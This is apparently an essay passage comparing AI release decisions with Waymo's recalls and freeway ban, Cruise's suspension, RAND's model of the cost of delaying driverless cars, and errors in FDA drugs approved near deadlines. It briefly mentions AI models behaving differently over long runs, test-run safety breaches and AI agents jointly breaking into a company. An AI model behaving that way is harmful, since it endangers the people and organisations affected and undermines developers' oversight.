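Waymo's recent problems have mostly come in situations where its overall crash rate is a poor measure of its safety. It began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025, but the IIHS study and Waymo's own benchmarks exclude freeways.

| Date | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | Recall of about 3,000 cars |
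| May 2026 | Entering flooded streets | Service paused in Georgia and Texas |
| May and June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | Freeway rides paused, then nearly 3,900 cars recalled |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes again | California ban on freeway driving, then a recall |
| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | A second recall |

The two November recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A recall of driverless cars usually means a software update. Waymo finished the update for hand signals on 6 November but was still working on the update for closed lanes two weeks later (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

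Some of Waymo's earlier repairs seem to have failed. The DMV called its cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering construction zones after the company took corrective action in the spring, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Federal regulators are also investigating whether its school bus fix worked, since most of the violations they were examining happened after Waymo said the repair was finished. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports. Two federal agencies are separately investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school, causing minor injuries.

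Millions of miles on city streets did not prepare Waymo's cars for closed freeway lanes. Similarly, a clean record with OpenAI's earlier models was a poor guide to how its long-running model would behave. Expanding in steps still limited the damage. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the freeway construction incidents in California, and it could stop driving on freeways while continuing on ordinary streets.

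Total crashes can also rise while the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, even though its crashes per mile were falling. Whether this is bad for the public depends on how many of Waymo's miles replaced human driving and how many added traffic.

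### Other explanations for Waymo's success

Waymo expanded slowly and outlasted Cruise, which expanded quickly. But two companies are a tiny sample, and they differed in many other ways.

Alphabet funded Waymo for 11 years before it had a public driverless service, and funding for that long without early sales is rare. GM also spent heavily on Cruise, so the parent companies probably differed less in how much they spent than in how long they were willing to wait. The cars also had different sensors and software. If Waymo's technology was better, Waymo might have done well even at Cruise's pace, and Cruise might have had a bad crash even if it had moved as slowly as Waymo.

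Cruise's dishonesty makes the comparison even harder. The DMV objected to what the company told it as well as to how its cars drove, and a full account on the first day might have shortened the suspension. Luck also mattered, because another driver started the crash. Still, expanding more slowly would have put fewer cars on the street while Cruise's software could not detect a person under the car.

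Delaying the sale of rides would not have prevented every serious accident. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian despite having a human supervisor at the wheel. Teoh and colleagues write that this death and the Cruise crash were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. A developer can therefore lose far more from one badly handled accident, even in testing, than from waiting.

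### RAND's calculation of the cost of waiting

The best-known argument against waiting is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND. They compared allowing driverless cars to be sold once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They made the comparison in 500 possible futures, which differed in how quickly people buy the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much people travel and how safe other cars become.

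RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures.

| | Early sale | Late sale |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when sales begin | 10% better than people | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer than people by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of all miles driverless by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Selling driverless cars early saved more lives over the long term in all 500 modelled futures, and in most of them over the short term. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the researchers estimated that it would save thousands more lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30.

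Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve faster when more people use them, because their software learns from driving in varied conditions. This is the argument for learning from use, applied to traffic. But a simplified version of their calculation suggests that this assumption matters less than it appears to. Suppose 37,000 people a year would die on American roads without driverless cars, roughly the number in 2016. The lives saved in a year are then

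37,000 × driverless share of miles × improvement in safety.

These are the totals by 2070 if the share and the improvement both rise in a straight line to RAND's values and the share then stays at 80 per cent.

| When sales begin, and how the cars improve | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 2020, 10% safer at first and 90% safer by 2035 | 777,000 |
| 2020, 10% safer at first and 90% safer only by 2040 | 760,000 |
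| 2020, 10% *more dangerous* at first and 90% safer by 2035 | 771,000 |
| 2020, 10% safer and never any better | 89,000 |
| 2040, 90% safer from the start | 400,000 |

The totals are lower than RAND's because they leave out growth in travel, but early sale still saves almost twice as many lives as late sale. In the second row, the cars don't learn from use and improve only as fast as they would have in private testing, which reduces the number of lives saved by just 2 per cent. Most of the gain comes from an earlier start to the slow replacement of old cars. Even the cars in the third row, which are at first more dangerous than human drivers, cause only about 30 extra deaths before they become safer, because hardly anyone owns one at that stage.

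The fourth row shows the real danger, which is releasing cars early and then failing to improve them. RAND's researchers also worried that a serious crash could cause a public backlash and stop the industry altogether. Cruise is a fair example of this, although only that company stopped, not the whole industry. Kalra thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect.

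Kalra's husband ran a driverless vehicle company when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work. The report's forecast of early sales was also too optimistic, since Waymo still runs its cars as taxis rather than selling them. RAND also admitted that nobody had an accepted method for showing that a car had reached a given level of safety before it was in wide use, a problem that applies equally to AI.

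### Medicines approved just before a deadline

Before drug companies can sell a medicine, they have to test it on people in a series of trials and persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to review deadlines, which by the late 1990s were 10 months for most drugs and 6 months for urgent ones. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

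In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn used the approval times of new drugs from 1950 to 2004 to study how these deadlines had changed approval decisions, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes. They reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were four to five times as likely as others to need a serious safety warning later or to be withdrawn. One of these was Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

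According to Relias Media's *News Briefs*, drugs that missed the deadline also did better than those that just met it. Reviewers might take longer over drugs that look risky, but if that alone explained the finding, the drugs that took longest should have done worst.

The FDA found mistakes in the data. Three of its staff, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, wrote to the journal to dispute the figures and the conclusion. Carpenter published a correction that acknowledged some of the mistakes but said the FDA's own records also contained errors, and he maintained that the link was real. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his new estimate that the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 per cent chance of a severe safety problem.

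That is only about 13 drugs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 24 per cent. Moving two or three drugs between groups could change the result noticeably, which is why the dispute over dates mattered. Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2012 study, so there is probably some effect, but the original estimate of a four- to five-fold difference is not reliable.

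If the effect is real, it comes more from fixed deadlines than from speed. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and his co-authors argued that the FDA could review drugs just as efficiently by relying more on staff and less on deadlines. An AI developer that has announced a launch date is in a similar position to a drug reviewer whose deadline is a week away.

### The health gained from faster approval

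Patients also suffer when a good medicine arrives late. In 2008, Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues published a cost-benefit analysis of the same law in the *Journal of Public Economics*.

They estimated that faster access to drugs was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies together, or 140,000 to 310,000 life-years if each year of life is valued at $100,000. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. Their deliberately extreme upper limit was about 56,000 life-years lost, so the smallest estimated gain was two and a half times the largest estimated loss.

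The estimate of gains uses what people paid for drugs, which is a much less direct measure than a count of lives. Spending is a poor guide to health when insurers pay or when a new drug is no better than an old one. The estimate of harm leaves out drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings. But the conclusion is compatible with Carpenter's, because extra reviewers could make approval faster and benefit patients overall even while rushed decisions near the deadline let some bad drugs through.

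### How far this evidence applies to frontier AI

Researchers could study cars and medicines because they could count both definite harms, such as crashes or heart attacks, and the opportunities for them, such as miles driven or prescriptions written. AI developers rarely publish both numbers. Anthropic did when it reported three breaches in 141,000 test runs, but nobody knows how many conversations it takes to produce one case of serious harm. Even for cars, American rules do not require companies to report their mileage, and the IIHS could do its calculation only because Waymo chose to publish its own.

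Researchers can also compare driverless taxis with people driving in the same city. Some uses of AI allow similar comparisons. A researcher could compare a chatbot's medical advice with a nurse's, or count the security flaws in code that a model and a programmer each wrote. The RAND argument applies fairly well to faults like these, and holding back a model that is already better than the alternative does harm. The argument applies less well where there is no human baseline, as with a thousand AI agents breaking into a company together.

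Regulators in both fields can force a company to stop. California barred Waymo from one type of road and said the ban would last until the company proved that its repairs worked. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, mostly set their own conditions for ending a delay. An outside authority isn't enough on its own, since Cruise gave regulators a false report, but the regulators could at least punish the company for doing so.

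The FDA also makes waiting easier for each drug company by requiring its rivals to wait too. A company earns nothing from a new medicine until the FDA approves it, but investors still pay for years of trials, partly because a patent stops rivals from copying the medicine in the meantime. An AI developer that waits has much weaker protection from its rivals.

The most important difference between these products and AI is how harm spreads. A faulty car can hurt the people near it, and a dangerous drug can hurt the people who take it, so a slow start keeps the early damage small. Waymo's cars share software and can all make the same mistake, but the company can take them off the road in a day. A popular chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people, and nobody can recall a model that thieves have copied. The worst harms people fear from AI would also affect people who don't use it.

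A small added risk of killing everyone can reverse RAND's conclusion when it is applied to AI. In RAND's two futures, selling driverless cars early saves about 520,000 more lives than selling them late. If releasing an AI system early had the same benefit but added even a 1 in 15,000 chance of killing everyone alive, the expected deaths would exceed the lives saved. Nobody has measured whether early release raises that chance or lowers it by showing developers what they need to fix.
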